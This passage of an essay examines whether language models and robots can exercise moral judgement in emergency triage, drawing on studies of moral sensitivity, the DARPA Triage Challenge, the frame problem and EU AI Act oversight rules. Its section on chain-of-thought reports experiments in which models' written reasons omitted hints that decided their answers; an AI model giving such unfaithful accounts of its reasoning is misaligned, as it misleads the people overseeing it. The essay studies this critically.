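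Rewording the dilemmas made little difference to the models' answers. When Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the sentences that carried the moral considerations, fewer than 9% of answers from three models changed, compared with 3% when the models received the original text again. Reversing the moral content of those sentences changed 23%. The models therefore responded more to meaning than to wording, but about three-quarters of their answers stayed the same after the reversal. The remaining clinical facts may have justified this in some cases. The experiment does not show how many physicians would have changed their answers.

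If every hospital in a city used the same model, its priorities would apply in all of them. The same would happen if an army copied one medic's priorities onto hundreds of devices. Chandak and colleagues suggest showing clinicians answers from several models, but someone would still have to pick the models and decide what to do when their answers differ.

A hospital could also tell a single model which priorities to follow. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CORDA* with ten smaller open models and 90 moral dilemmas, some of them medical. Without instructions, nine of the ten put avoiding direct harm to a person ahead of reducing total harm. All ten changed their answers when given an explicit ranking of rules, but several did not follow it consistently, even when it placed humans above animals and animals above robots.

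## Do current systems notice what matters when nobody points it out?

A hospital can tell a language model which priorities to follow, but the model can apply them only to the facts it notices. In most tests, whoever wrote the case has already done much of the selection. The courier case, for example, includes a deadline, a promised delivery and an injured stranger, but leaves out the temperature of the cool box and everything else on the radio.

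Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this "pre-highlighting". They say authors do it by keeping only details whose moral importance is unmistakable, leaving out anything striking but irrelevant, choosing loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ending with a forced choice. Authors also benefit because readers ordinarily assume that a writer mentions only what matters.

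### The courier case without an author

Suppose a robot drives the blood van, leaves at 14:00 and receives this in its first six minutes:

| Time | Source | Message or reading |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Dispatcher | One box of blood for theatre 2, wanted by 14:40 |
| 14:01 | Navigation | Arrival at 14:25 |
| 14:02 | Radio, unit 3 | Back at base, kettle broken again |
| 14:03 | Radio, unit 5 | All crews at the stadium until about 15:00 |
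| 14:04 | Radio, hospital | Theatre 2 running behind, please tell the porter |
| 14:05 | Cool box | 4.1 °C, normal |
| 14:06 | Front camera | Bicycle on the verge, dark object beside it, probably a bag (62%) |
| 14:06 | Microphone | Dog barking |

Nothing here mentions an injury, a duty or a choice. The camera's software labels the dark object a bag, with a 38% chance that it is something else, and the bicycle makes a fallen cyclist a serious possibility. If there is a cyclist, unit 5's message means that an ambulance probably won't come for almost an hour. The message for the porter suggests that the blood could arrive after 14:40 without harm. Both messages came before they were relevant to the robot's task. The robot would have to recall them, connect them with the bicycle and slow down to look again, all within a few seconds. In the written case, the words "injured stranger" make most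 of these steps unnecessary.

### Two experiments with buried facts

Kilov and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. For each short case, a model listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action and named other information that might be relevant. Members of the public did the same five tasks. Other members of the public then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one for each task.

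The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas and 590 assessors. In one dilemma, a doctor in a war zone has enough medicine for either a young child or an elderly person, and the text includes a reason for choosing each.

The second used 12 new scenarios and 586 assessors. The researchers took unpublished stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and placed the relevant features among irrelevant ones. In one scenario, Sakura stands beside her sister, who is in a coma on a breathing machine. The text describes the white walls, the hospital smell and the sisters' love of windsurfing, and mentions in half a sentence that the machine "was also needed elsewhere". In another, a volunteer visits a home to check whether it is suitable for a cat and meets three thin children in clothes with holes. Like the courier, he has to notice something outside his task.

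The researchers scored each model relative to the lay answers. The logistic formula from the kidney studies converts each score into the chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer, with zero meaning an even chance.

The table shows the scores for identifying relevant features, with that chance in brackets. A dash means no statistically significant difference from the lay answers.

| | Published dilemmas | New scenarios |
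|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | did not take part | – |

On the published dilemmas, no model did significantly worse than lay people at any of the five tasks. In the new scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.34) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.17) also did worse at weighting the features. But no model differed significantly from lay people at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion. Models seem to have reasoned about as well as people did once they had found the relevant facts.

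The differences are modest, since even Claude's answers won about four comparisons in ten. Assessors also disagreed a good deal. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of those who judged the same pair sided with the majority, compared with the roughly 64% that random choices would produce with eight or nine assessors per pair.

The choice of answers also favoured people, because the researchers used the best of about five lay answers for each case but only the first answer from each model. This makes the models' results on the published dilemmas more impressive and may explain part of their deficit in the new scenarios.

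The philosophers' answers were no better than the lay ones on any task, which surprised the researchers. This result may mean that training in moral philosophy does not help people spot what matters. But the researchers had only three philosophers' answers to choose from per case, and the assessors, who were not philosophers, may not have recognised a more careful analysis.

It is also hard to say why the models did worse the second time. The published dilemmas may have been in their training data. The new scenarios had fewer loaded words as well as more clutter, and the models were compared with different people. To isolate the effect of clutter, researchers would need to present the same case with and without it.

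### The same case with and without noise

Members of the same group have since done this in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 cases about concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from personal relationships to institutions. They then had eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, list the morally relevant features of each original case and of five noisy versions. Three versions put an unrelated positive, neutral or negative story before the case, one added irrelevant details to it, and one placed it after an unrelated chat.

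The researchers measured how similar each model's list for the noisy case was to its own list for the original, but nobody judged whether the lists were good. They used a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning, matched every feature to the closest one in the other list, and averaged the similarities. A score of 1 means the same meaning. Lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, and the researchers treated this as the floor.

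The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, well above their floors. Noise often changed the number of features a model listed, but apparently not the list's subject. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored close to or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a failure.

The researchers present their 2026 results as more optimistic than their 2025 ones, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. In 2025, people judged whether a model's list was better than a person's, while the 2026 study compared two lists from the same model. A model that overlooks the same important fact with and without noise would do badly in the 2025 test and perfectly in the 2026 one. Kilov and colleagues similarly concede that a model that always gave generic answers would look stable without being sensitive to anything.

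The cases differ too. The 2026 procedure favoured cases with the clearest moral vocabulary, and the added details only had to dilute it. A model can ignore an irrelevant story and still react to a word like "betrayed", so the test measures resistance to distraction better than it measures the ability to find important facts that nobody has pointed out. The newer models may also be better, since none of the six from 2025 was among the eight tested in 2026. Testing the 2026 models on the 2025 scenarios, with human assessors, would help separate these explanations.

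An average similarity score can also hide the kind of mistake that matters most in triage. Suppose a model lists five features of a roadside case. In the noisy version, it names four of them again, with a similarity of 0.95 each, but omits that the stranger has stopped breathing. The closest match for that feature scores 0.60. The average is (4 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.88, higher than any of the eight models' averages. A hospital would want to know how often a model omits a feature that decides the case.

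### Reacting to the right facts

After a model notices a fact, it still has to weigh it correctly in its choice. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested this with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. The study changed each dilemma in up to three ways, by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

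In the courier case, the rule might be that drivers must never interrupt a blood delivery. The first change would add that stopping could prevent a death, the second that the stranger is screaming in terror, and the third that the stranger is the medic's brother.

Each of the 22 models answered every version 60 times, with varied wording and order of options. In the original dilemmas, 19 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all became more willing to break it after the changes, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that originally kept the rule most firmly shifted about as much as the others.

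In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, judgements shifted by a similar amount, but in response to different changes. Replacing a stranger with someone close moved people most (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and the explicit benefit (8.3), whereas most models responded most strongly to the explicit benefit. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor predictor of whether its judgements would shift in the same cases as theirs. GPT-4o mini agreed with respondents on 65% of the original scenarios, and its shifts correlated with theirs at between 0.28 and 0.50. An older open model agreed on only 35%, yet its correlation reached 0.61 for vivid suffering. With 20 scenarios, however, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance.

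It is not obvious that models should change their triage answers in the same ways people do. A medic should not treat a patient first because the two are related. Screaming is a poor guide to urgency, because a person who can scream is breathing, and the quiet casualty nearby may not be. The models' response to having the benefit stated is more concerning. Sauter and Schirmer designed that change to make the consequences explicit without altering them, so a reader who had already understood them would have little reason to change the answer. People changed their answers too, but the models' stronger response suggests that they depend at least partly on having the important fact pointed out.

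Sauter and Schirmer could increase or decrease this sensitivity by altering a model's internal activity. A designer using this technique for triage would still have to decide which reactions to reduce, since making a system less responsive to screaming should not also make it less responsive to a report of heavy bleeding.

### Testing for competence

These experiments are part of a wider effort to find out why a model gives a particular answer. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In version A, the three medics all stop and so perform equally well, but the one who merely copies colleagues would be less competent by this definition.

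Haas and colleagues argue that competence matters for predicting what a model will do and for deciding how far the public should trust it. They expect competence to be hard to test, because many moral and non-moral considerations affect a decision and because a system used around the world will serve people with different moral views. UAB, where co-author May works, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision that should wait for evidence of competence.

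*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) criticises tests that mainly check whether models match human judgements. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduces a benchmark that evaluates how models reason about moral questions as well as the conclusions they reach.

Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations, and the log from the blood van could be adapted for both. An adversarial test might replace the broken kettle with a flat tyre on unit 3's ambulance, which should not affect the robot's decision. A confirmatory test might change unit 5's message to say that an ambulance is two minutes from the bicycle, which should affect it. A model that always gives the same answer would pass only the adversarial test, while one that reacts to every new detail would pass only the confirmatory test. The 2026 noise experiment made only changes that should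 not affect the decision, so it could not detect a model that always gives the same answer.

### Asking for what is missing

Some of the facts that decide a case may be missing from the log, and a person who recognises this can telephone to ask for them. Kilov and colleagues' 2025 experiments included a similar task, which was to name further information that might be relevant. On the published dilemmas, assessors preferred the answers of DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to those of lay people. In the new scenarios, only Gemini kept a notable advantage.

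But the researchers had asked every respondent what else might be relevant. A model can infer from the question that something may be missing, and there is no penalty for a long list. A medic on the road has to think to ask, and then choose a question worth the delay.

A simple calculation shows what makes a question worth asking. Suppose that in version B, driving on does 6 units of harm to the stranger, while stopping does 10 units of harm to the hospital patient if the patient cannot wait, and none otherwise. The medic thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient can wait.

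- Driving on has an expected harm of 6.
- Stopping has an expected harm of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so without more information the medic drives on.
- If the medic calls first, then stops only if the patient can wait, the expected harm is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.2.

The call prevents 1.8 units of harm on average, so it is worth making if the delay does less harm than that. If leaving the stranger did 12 units of harm, the medic would stop regardless of what the hospital said, so the call would not help with this choice. Seeking information well therefore means finding the few questions whose answers could change the decision. A model could produce an excellent list of relevant questions and still ask the wrong one first, or ask so many that the delay harms the stranger.

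The triage conversations used by Srirag and colleagues provide some evidence about newer models. Most of the models tested decided too early. The nurse in the conversation was already asking the questions, so the models only had to recognise that they needed more information before deciding.

### Revising the plan

In the same conversations, models often failed to use later facts to correct an early judgement. However, those facts told the models more about conditions that were not changing, whereas in a disaster an observation can be right when a medic makes it and wrong ten minutes later.

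Responding to a change in a patient's condition calls for a different kind of updating from learning an old fact late. If a patient mentions late in a conversation that they take blood thinners, that was true from the start, so every earlier judgement needs rechecking. If a patient's pulse was strong at 14:10 and is weak at 14:25, the first reading was not a mistake, but the medic should stop relying on it. The patient's blood group, however, will not have changed. A planner therefore has to know how quickly each kind of fact goes out of date and return to the patients most likely to have worsened, which leaves less time for others.

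This problem didn't arise for the rescue vehicles on the grid, because every victim had the same deadline and the programs had that information. Triage robots have to deal with the problem, and DARPA has included it in a competition.

### Finding casualties in smoke and darkness

The DARPA Triage Challenge, a separate programme from In the Moment, tested whether drones and ground robots can find and assess casualties from a distance. The 2025 event took place in Perry, Georgia, on courses that simulated a C-130 aircraft crash and a night ambush. DARPA (2025) says smoke, darkness and visual obstructions complicated the task. Some casualties walked about, and others lay partly or completely hidden.

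According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for that event, a robot earned 5 points for locating a casualty accurately. It gained 4 points for correctly reporting whether the person had severe bleeding and lost 2 for getting it wrong, with smaller rewards for details such as heart rate. It could also earn points by reassessing a casualty, but only if its first assessment had been right and the casualty's condition had since changed.

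These rules reward guessing. A robot that guessed at random whether each casualty had severe bleeding would gain an average of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 point per casualty, and the form had no option for "unknown". A medic would want to know when a robot's assessment is uncertain, but a team whose robot reported uncertainty would have scored lower than one whose robot guessed.

DART came first with 728 points, followed by RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, with 630. Results varied widely between the two courses. DART scored 536 on one and 192 on the other, and UAS-DTU did better on the course where DART did worse. Two of the nine teams scored 36 points or fewer in total. The published totals do not list the points for reassessment separately, so they do not show how well the robots noticed that a patient had deteriorated.

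The finals followed in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page, robots first had to pass separate tests of finding casualties, triaging them rapidly, assessing them in detail and measuring their vital signs. They lost points for reporting casualties who were not there. The teams that qualified then worked with human medics, and half of the score for this stage depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties.

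Herschbach (2026) reports for the university in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* that RoboScout won the $1.5 million prize. Its drones and robot dogs carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones, and they send medics a map with a coloured pin for each victim. Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, describes a rehearsal with a simulated 13-vehicle pile-up, in which the machines spent 10 minutes locating and assessing victims before the first medics went in. The dogs can also talk to victims, so they can ask for information as well as detect it.

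UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half. The team also identified three casualties who had seemed stable but were deteriorating from internal bleeding. This is promising evidence that machines can notice what people would miss, but it comes from one winning team and simulated patients.

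UA.News adds that people controlled the robots manually for almost 40% of each run. DARPA gave a 15-point bonus to teams whose machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the time, so the team may have used about as much manual control as the bonus allowed. The figure therefore does not show how well the robots would have managed alone. Jeremy Pamplin, who runs the programme, says developers still need to check the models on data from real trauma patients, because the teams trained them mostly in simulated conditions.

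The competition's organisers also decided in advance what the robots should look for. A robot assigned to find casualties will examine a dark object beside a bicycle because that is its task. The van's task is to deliver blood, so its camera software can label the object a bag and the van can drive on.

### The frame problem

A self-driving van programmed to check every object on the roadside would never arrive. Such a vehicle needs a way to identify which facts bear on its choice without examining every one. Philosophers call this the frame problem, although the name first referred to a narrower problem in logic.

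John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described that difficulty in 1969. A program that reasons about actions needs a description of what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. For example, driving the van changes its position but not the patient's blood group. With 10 actions and 50 facts, a programmer might have to write 500 statements, most of them specifying that an action leaves a fact unchanged. One remedy is a default rule, of the kind Horty uses, that facts stay the same unless something changes them. This works well for facts like blood group, but it works badly when a patient is bleeding, because their condition worsens if nobody does anything.

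The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the trolley holding the battery, but the bomb is on the trolley too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the trolley will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot is built to ignore irrelevant side effects, and the bomb goes off while it is listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

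Language models have made this problem much easier for written material. They have learned from enormous amounts of text which facts people tend to mention together and treat as important, so they can work without a programmer's list of what to ignore and without testing each fact by logical proof. In the 2026 noise experiment, the models kept naming much the same moral features after reading an unrelated story or chat, which is reasonable evidence of this ability and something Dennett's robots could not have done.

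Much of the problem remains, however, because a person or program has to produce the text. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 10,800 in the van's first six minutes. If a simpler program chooses which frames to describe, the language model can notice only what appears in those descriptions. In the log, that program labelled a possible casualty "probably a bag". A model that reads only the label can request a closer look, but it first has to infer that the label might be wrong.

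Whether a fact is relevant also depends on the other facts, as particularists stress about moral reasons. The stadium message matters only if there is a casualty, and a bag matters more if it lies beside a bicycle. Unlike a hand-written system, a language model can represent such combinations without a rule for each. But it has no general way to tell that it has overlooked one, and a fluent list of relevant features can look complete even when one is missing.

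### Which gaps have researchers measured?

Evidence about these abilities comes from systems of different ages, and these studies do not cover some of the abilities that matter most on the road.

| Ability | Systems tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the same moral features despite noise | Eight models from 2026 | Content largely stable, number of features often not |
| Waiting for enough information and using later facts | 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Far below experienced clinicians |
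| Finding and assessing simulated casualties | Robots in the 2026 finals | Large benefit to medics from the winning team, with partial manual control |
| Changing a judgement for the same reasons as people | 22 models of various ages, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shifts of similar size for different reasons |
| Naming relevant features as well as people in scenarios without loaded words | Six models from 2024 and early 2025 | Three did worse |
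| Naming missing information when asked | The same six models | As good as lay people or better on published dilemmas |
| Judging whether a question is worth the delay | None | Unknown |
| Noticing a casualty during a different task | None | Unknown |

Newer models may no longer be weak at spotting unmarked features, or the newer test may not measure this weakness because it keeps the loaded words. But models from 2026 tested poorly at waiting for information and using later facts.

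The last row describes what the courier has to do first, and a test of it would not be hard to build. Researchers could give a model the van's log line by line, ask it only to report the expected arrival time every two minutes, and record whether it mentions the bicycle. They would also need logs in which the dark object really is a bag, and would have to count unnecessary stops as errors, as DARPA does with false alarms, so that a model could not pass by flagging everything. Researchers already test medics in virtual reality, and a virtual reality version of this test would also show whether the system turns its camera towards the verge before anyone has described what is there.

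## Is choosing the right patient enough for moral judgement?

Suppose a triage system always picked the patient whom a wise and experienced medic would pick, and on the road stopped or drove on exactly when that medic would. No current system comes close, but imagining one sets aside every complaint about wrong answers. Several philosophers think such a system would still lack something needed for moral judgement.

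### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons. Both apply, with some changes, to any machine that decides who lives. The first has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write that judgement down as a complete set of principles.
2. Nobody can do this, because any code will meet cases where following it mechanically would be wrong.
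3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise is the particularists' view, and the difficulty of writing rules for the courier gives it some support. The first premise is weaker. It fits default rules and planning agents, whose designers had to state each principle, but a language model learns from text and examples without being given a list of moral principles. The model follows exact instructions for multiplying numbers, but these are no more a moral code than the chemistry of a medic's brain is. Even if moral judgement is too subtle for rules, a machine that learns from cases might acquire it, though only tests could show whether it had.

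The second argument is harder to answer because it applies even if the machine chooses well. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) summarises it as the claim that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as humans do, because they cannot act for the right reasons. Purves and his co-authors imagine a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but does so out of hatred. In triage, the equivalent would be a medic who despises civilians and always treats soldiers first. On a night when the soldiers happen to be the worst injured, this medic treats everyone in the right order, but most people would still object to having such a medic on the team.

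The objection is partly that the medic's attitude insults the civilians, and partly that the medic will choose the wrong patient if the worst injured tomorrow are civilians. A machine has no contempt for anyone, so the insult may be absent, but it could still choose the wrong patient in later cases if its good choices depend on a coincidence.

Simpson considers the argument unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) instead replies that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal, so a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons may be morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This reply works less well for triage systems trained on medics' choices, because they can copy a medic's bias without sharing the motive. Purves and his co-authors also accept that their objection can be outweighed, for instance if machines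 made far fewer mistakes than people.

All of this assumes that machines cannot act for reasons. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, explain that philosophers usually define agency as the capacity to act intentionally, and often link intention to mental states. Some authors hold that an AI system can act for reasons without a mind. If they are wrong, no triage test will show whether a system acts for reasons. But if they are right, a system acts for a reason when a particular consideration leads it to choose as it does, and researchers can investigate that.

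### Do a model's stated reasons drive its answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model might write that it is sending the stranger to hospital because he takes blood thinners and has hit his head. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that people should not treat such text as an explanation without further checks. They call an explanation faithful only if the answer depends on the stated steps and those steps leave out nothing critical. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, but accept that a model can accurately report bad reasoning.

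A correct answer does not show that the explanation is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can give a complete and correct clinical answer even when its stated reasoning did not cause that answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models often write their reasons to fit an answer they have already reached.

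A more innocent explanation for some of this is that a reason can contribute to a decision even when removing it would not change the outcome. A medic may diagnose shock because a casualty is grey, sweating and has a weak pulse. If any two of these signs would have been enough, hiding one would not change the diagnosis, even though the medic relied on all three. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing steps one at a time gives only a lower bound on their influence.

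Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models after the removals, by 1 to 5 percentage points. The reported rate of improvement was higher than the rate of harm, but this comparison is misleading because the rate of improvement covers only the questions that a model first got wrong (8 out of 100 for ChatGPT), while the rate of harm covers the rest.

Their experiment with hints is more worrying. When the researchers added a line saying that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. The hint appeared in about half of Claude's explanations and almost none of the other two models' explanations. The written reasons therefore often left out what had probably decided the answer. In an emergency department, a wrong triage tag from an earlier shift could have the same effect.

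Smaller open models also did badly in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), which reversed clinically important details, for example by changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever". The models' written reasoning mentioned the new wording in only 10.5% of cases. Corrupting that reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged.

Other evidence is more favourable to the models. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small models puzzles that required them to look up a chain of facts about invented words. At the point where a model wrote one of its steps, the researchers replaced its internal activity with activity from a run in which that step had a different answer. If the model was using the step, its final answer should have changed to the one that followed from the replacement. This happened 77% of the time with the larger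 model and 55% with the smaller one, but only 30% when the smaller model was given the longest puzzles.

The tasks may explain much of the difference. A model can't have memorised facts about invented words, so it has to work through the steps. It may produce the answer to a familiar exam question from memory and add the reasons afterwards. If so, stated reasons would be most informative in new cases that need several steps and least informative in routine ones. That would be useful in triage, but nobody has yet tested it there.

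Models also tend to explain their moral choices in the same lofty language whatever the case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six dilemmas, one of them about a broken promise. Another language model classified the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% of people's. The models' justifications broadly matched their choices, but a few models, including Llama 4 Scout, appealed to high principles while choosing actions that the researchers associated with lower stages.

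Kasat and colleagues call this incoherence. That seems too strong, because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and people at different stages can choose the same action. Still, the uniform language shows that we can learn little about a particular choice from a noble-sounding justification.

These experiments show that someone who wants to know a model's reasons has to change the facts and see whether its choice changes. People's explanations are unreliable too, as the kidney interviews suggested, so a hospital should be cautious about taking either a model's or a person's explanation at face value. The experiments do not support a general claim that machines never act for reasons, at least if something can act for a reason without having a mind.

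### What the medic still owes

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a soldier who must leave injured civilians to die because stopping to help would endanger fellow soldiers and break direct orders. The soldier may be sure that leaving is right and still find it heart-wrenching. The paper contrasts this with a case like Ross's, in which someone misses coffee with a friend to help a collapsed child. It would be odd to lie awake over the missed coffee, but a soldier who felt nothing about the civilians would seem to have missed something important.

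The philosopher Bernard Williams explained such cases in 1965 by comparing conflicts of obligation with conflicts of belief. Someone who believes that a train leaves at six, and then reads in the timetable that it leaves at seven, gives up the first belief and has no reason to regret doing so. But when the soldier decides that the fellow soldiers' safety matters more, the civilians still have a claim to help, which the soldier has not met.

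Philosophers call what is left over when one duty outweighs another the moral remainder. This idea fits Ross's view that an outweighed duty is still a real one. Some philosophers go further and say every option is wrong in the worst dilemmas, while others say a person who does the best thing available does nothing wrong. The soldier can owe the civilians something on either view.

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane use Williams's related term, "moral residue", for the feelings that follow such a choice, including guilt, distress and self-doubt. A machine may have no feelings, but it could still act on the unmet duty. Suppose the camera on the blood van confirms that there is an injured cyclist beside the bicycle, and the van rightly drives on because treatment would take too long. It could then do several things:

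- tell the cyclist, through a loudspeaker, why it is leaving and when help should come;
- give the cyclist's position to the ambulance service;
- keep the cyclist on a list of people it has left without help, with the time and the reason;
- go back after the delivery if nobody else has reached the cyclist;
- report the conflict, so that the hospital can consider keeping a second unit of blood or sending two vehicles.

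Going back for the cyclist could matter a great deal. The van passed the bicycle at 14:06 and should reach the hospital 19 minutes later, at 14:25. If it unloads quickly and turns round, it can be back at about 14:44. The ambulance crews are at the stadium until about 15:00, so a robot that treated its job as done once it had made the right choice would leave the cyclist alone for at least 16 minutes longer than necessary.

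A robot scored only on rescues gets no extra credit for going back to someone it has passed, so designers would have to add this behaviour deliberately. Most tests of language models end once the model names a patient. A test could continue the case by announcing that an ambulance is now free, then check whether the model mentions the person it left waiting.

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite research in which people were outraged at anyone who found it easy to decide which of two sick boys should receive the only liver. They also note that even many utilitarians think some reluctance to abandon innocent people tends to make a person act better overall, though the person should sometimes override it. Designers could copy that benefit without the feeling by requiring stronger evidence before a machine abandons anyone.

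An apology is harder for a machine to copy. If the cyclist dies, the family may want someone to be sorry, and a message of regret from a machine that feels none would be false. A person from the hospital could apologize sincerely if they accept some responsibility for what the van did. The machine's lack of feeling is also partly an advantage, because distress can slow medics down and stay with them for years. The case for requiring the machine to feel regret seems weak to me if people are willing to express it, but there is a strong case for requiring the machine to follow up on unmet duties.

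### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, such as labels, numbers and words, and computers do it extremely well. Judgement, in his sense, is careful thought by someone who is committed to the world those representations describe and accepts responsibility for getting it right. Smith argues that existing methods do not lead to judgement, though he does not rule out that a machine could someday have it.

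For example, if the van's camera labels something "probably a bag", a system that only reckons will use that label in its next calculation, but a medic who cares whether someone is lying there will look again, because the label could be false.

An engineer can reply that a program can look again without caring, by calculating how bad a mistake would be and checking its labels more thoroughly when lives depend on them. Smith's defenders can answer that this covers only the errors an engineer has foreseen, whereas a committed person also notices when the whole description of a situation is wrong. That is plausible, but committed people can miss such errors too. The seminary students in a hurry were presumably committed to helping people, and many did not realise that the man in the doorway might be ill.

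If a system chose correctly in every case, commitment could not improve its choices, but nobody can observe every case. A system with a true error rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 test cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but only for cases like those in the test. Smith's distinction matters most in an unfamiliar disaster, where people cannot rely on past results.

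Skerker, Purves and Jenkins go further in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, arguing that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. Their argument concerns soldiers, who on their account give up the right not to be attacked only to other human combatants. Patients give up no such right, so that part of the argument does not apply to triage. The claim about understanding might, but its defenders would need to explain what understanding adds if a system already reliably protects life, checks its own labels and returns to the people it left behind. If it adds conscious concern, no behavioural test of a triage system can show whether that concern is present.

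### Who answers for a wrong choice?

Suppose the van's software mistakes the cyclist for a bag, the van drives on, and the cyclist dies. The programmers did not choose this outcome, the dispatcher did not control the van, and punishing the van would be pointless. If fair blame requires knowledge and control, it seems nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a machine that learns does something its makers and users could not predict. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007.

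The usual reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. The camera's developers knew how often it mislabels people. Someone decided that a 38% chance that the object wasn't a bag did not justify slowing down, and the hospital decided to use the van after seeing its test results or failing to ask for them. Each of them can be asked to justify a decision they controlled.

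Blame is only one kind of accountability. A court can order a company to pay compensation without finding that anyone was careless, and a hospital can owe a patient's family an explanation even when nobody deserves punishment. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, but that is also true when human medics make honest mistakes.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several systems work together. Ranisch and Salloch note that one AI agent's output can become another's input, so errors can compound. In the van, one program labels the object and another plans the route. The planner's developers can blame the label, while the labeling program's developers can say they never intended a label with 62% confidence to decide whether to stop. Before the van sets out, a hospital could prevent some of this by naming the person responsible for the confidence threshold.

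*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI systems that make clinical decisions. A separate ethics module would review each decision and record the trade-offs it considered. People could question or reject the system's decisions, and the record would identify who did so. Certain conditions, such as a high-risk or irreversible step, would automatically bring in a human.

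The record would be useful, but it would include the system's written reasoning, and the experiments on stated reasons show that such reasoning may leave out what decided the choice. Investigators would also need the original sensor data and the exact software version so that they could rerun the case with one fact changed.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, along with systems that set priorities for sending out ambulances and other emergency services. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems to record events automatically.

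Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of malfunction, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A person significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can also have a right to a clear explanation of its role, which could help patients who had to wait.

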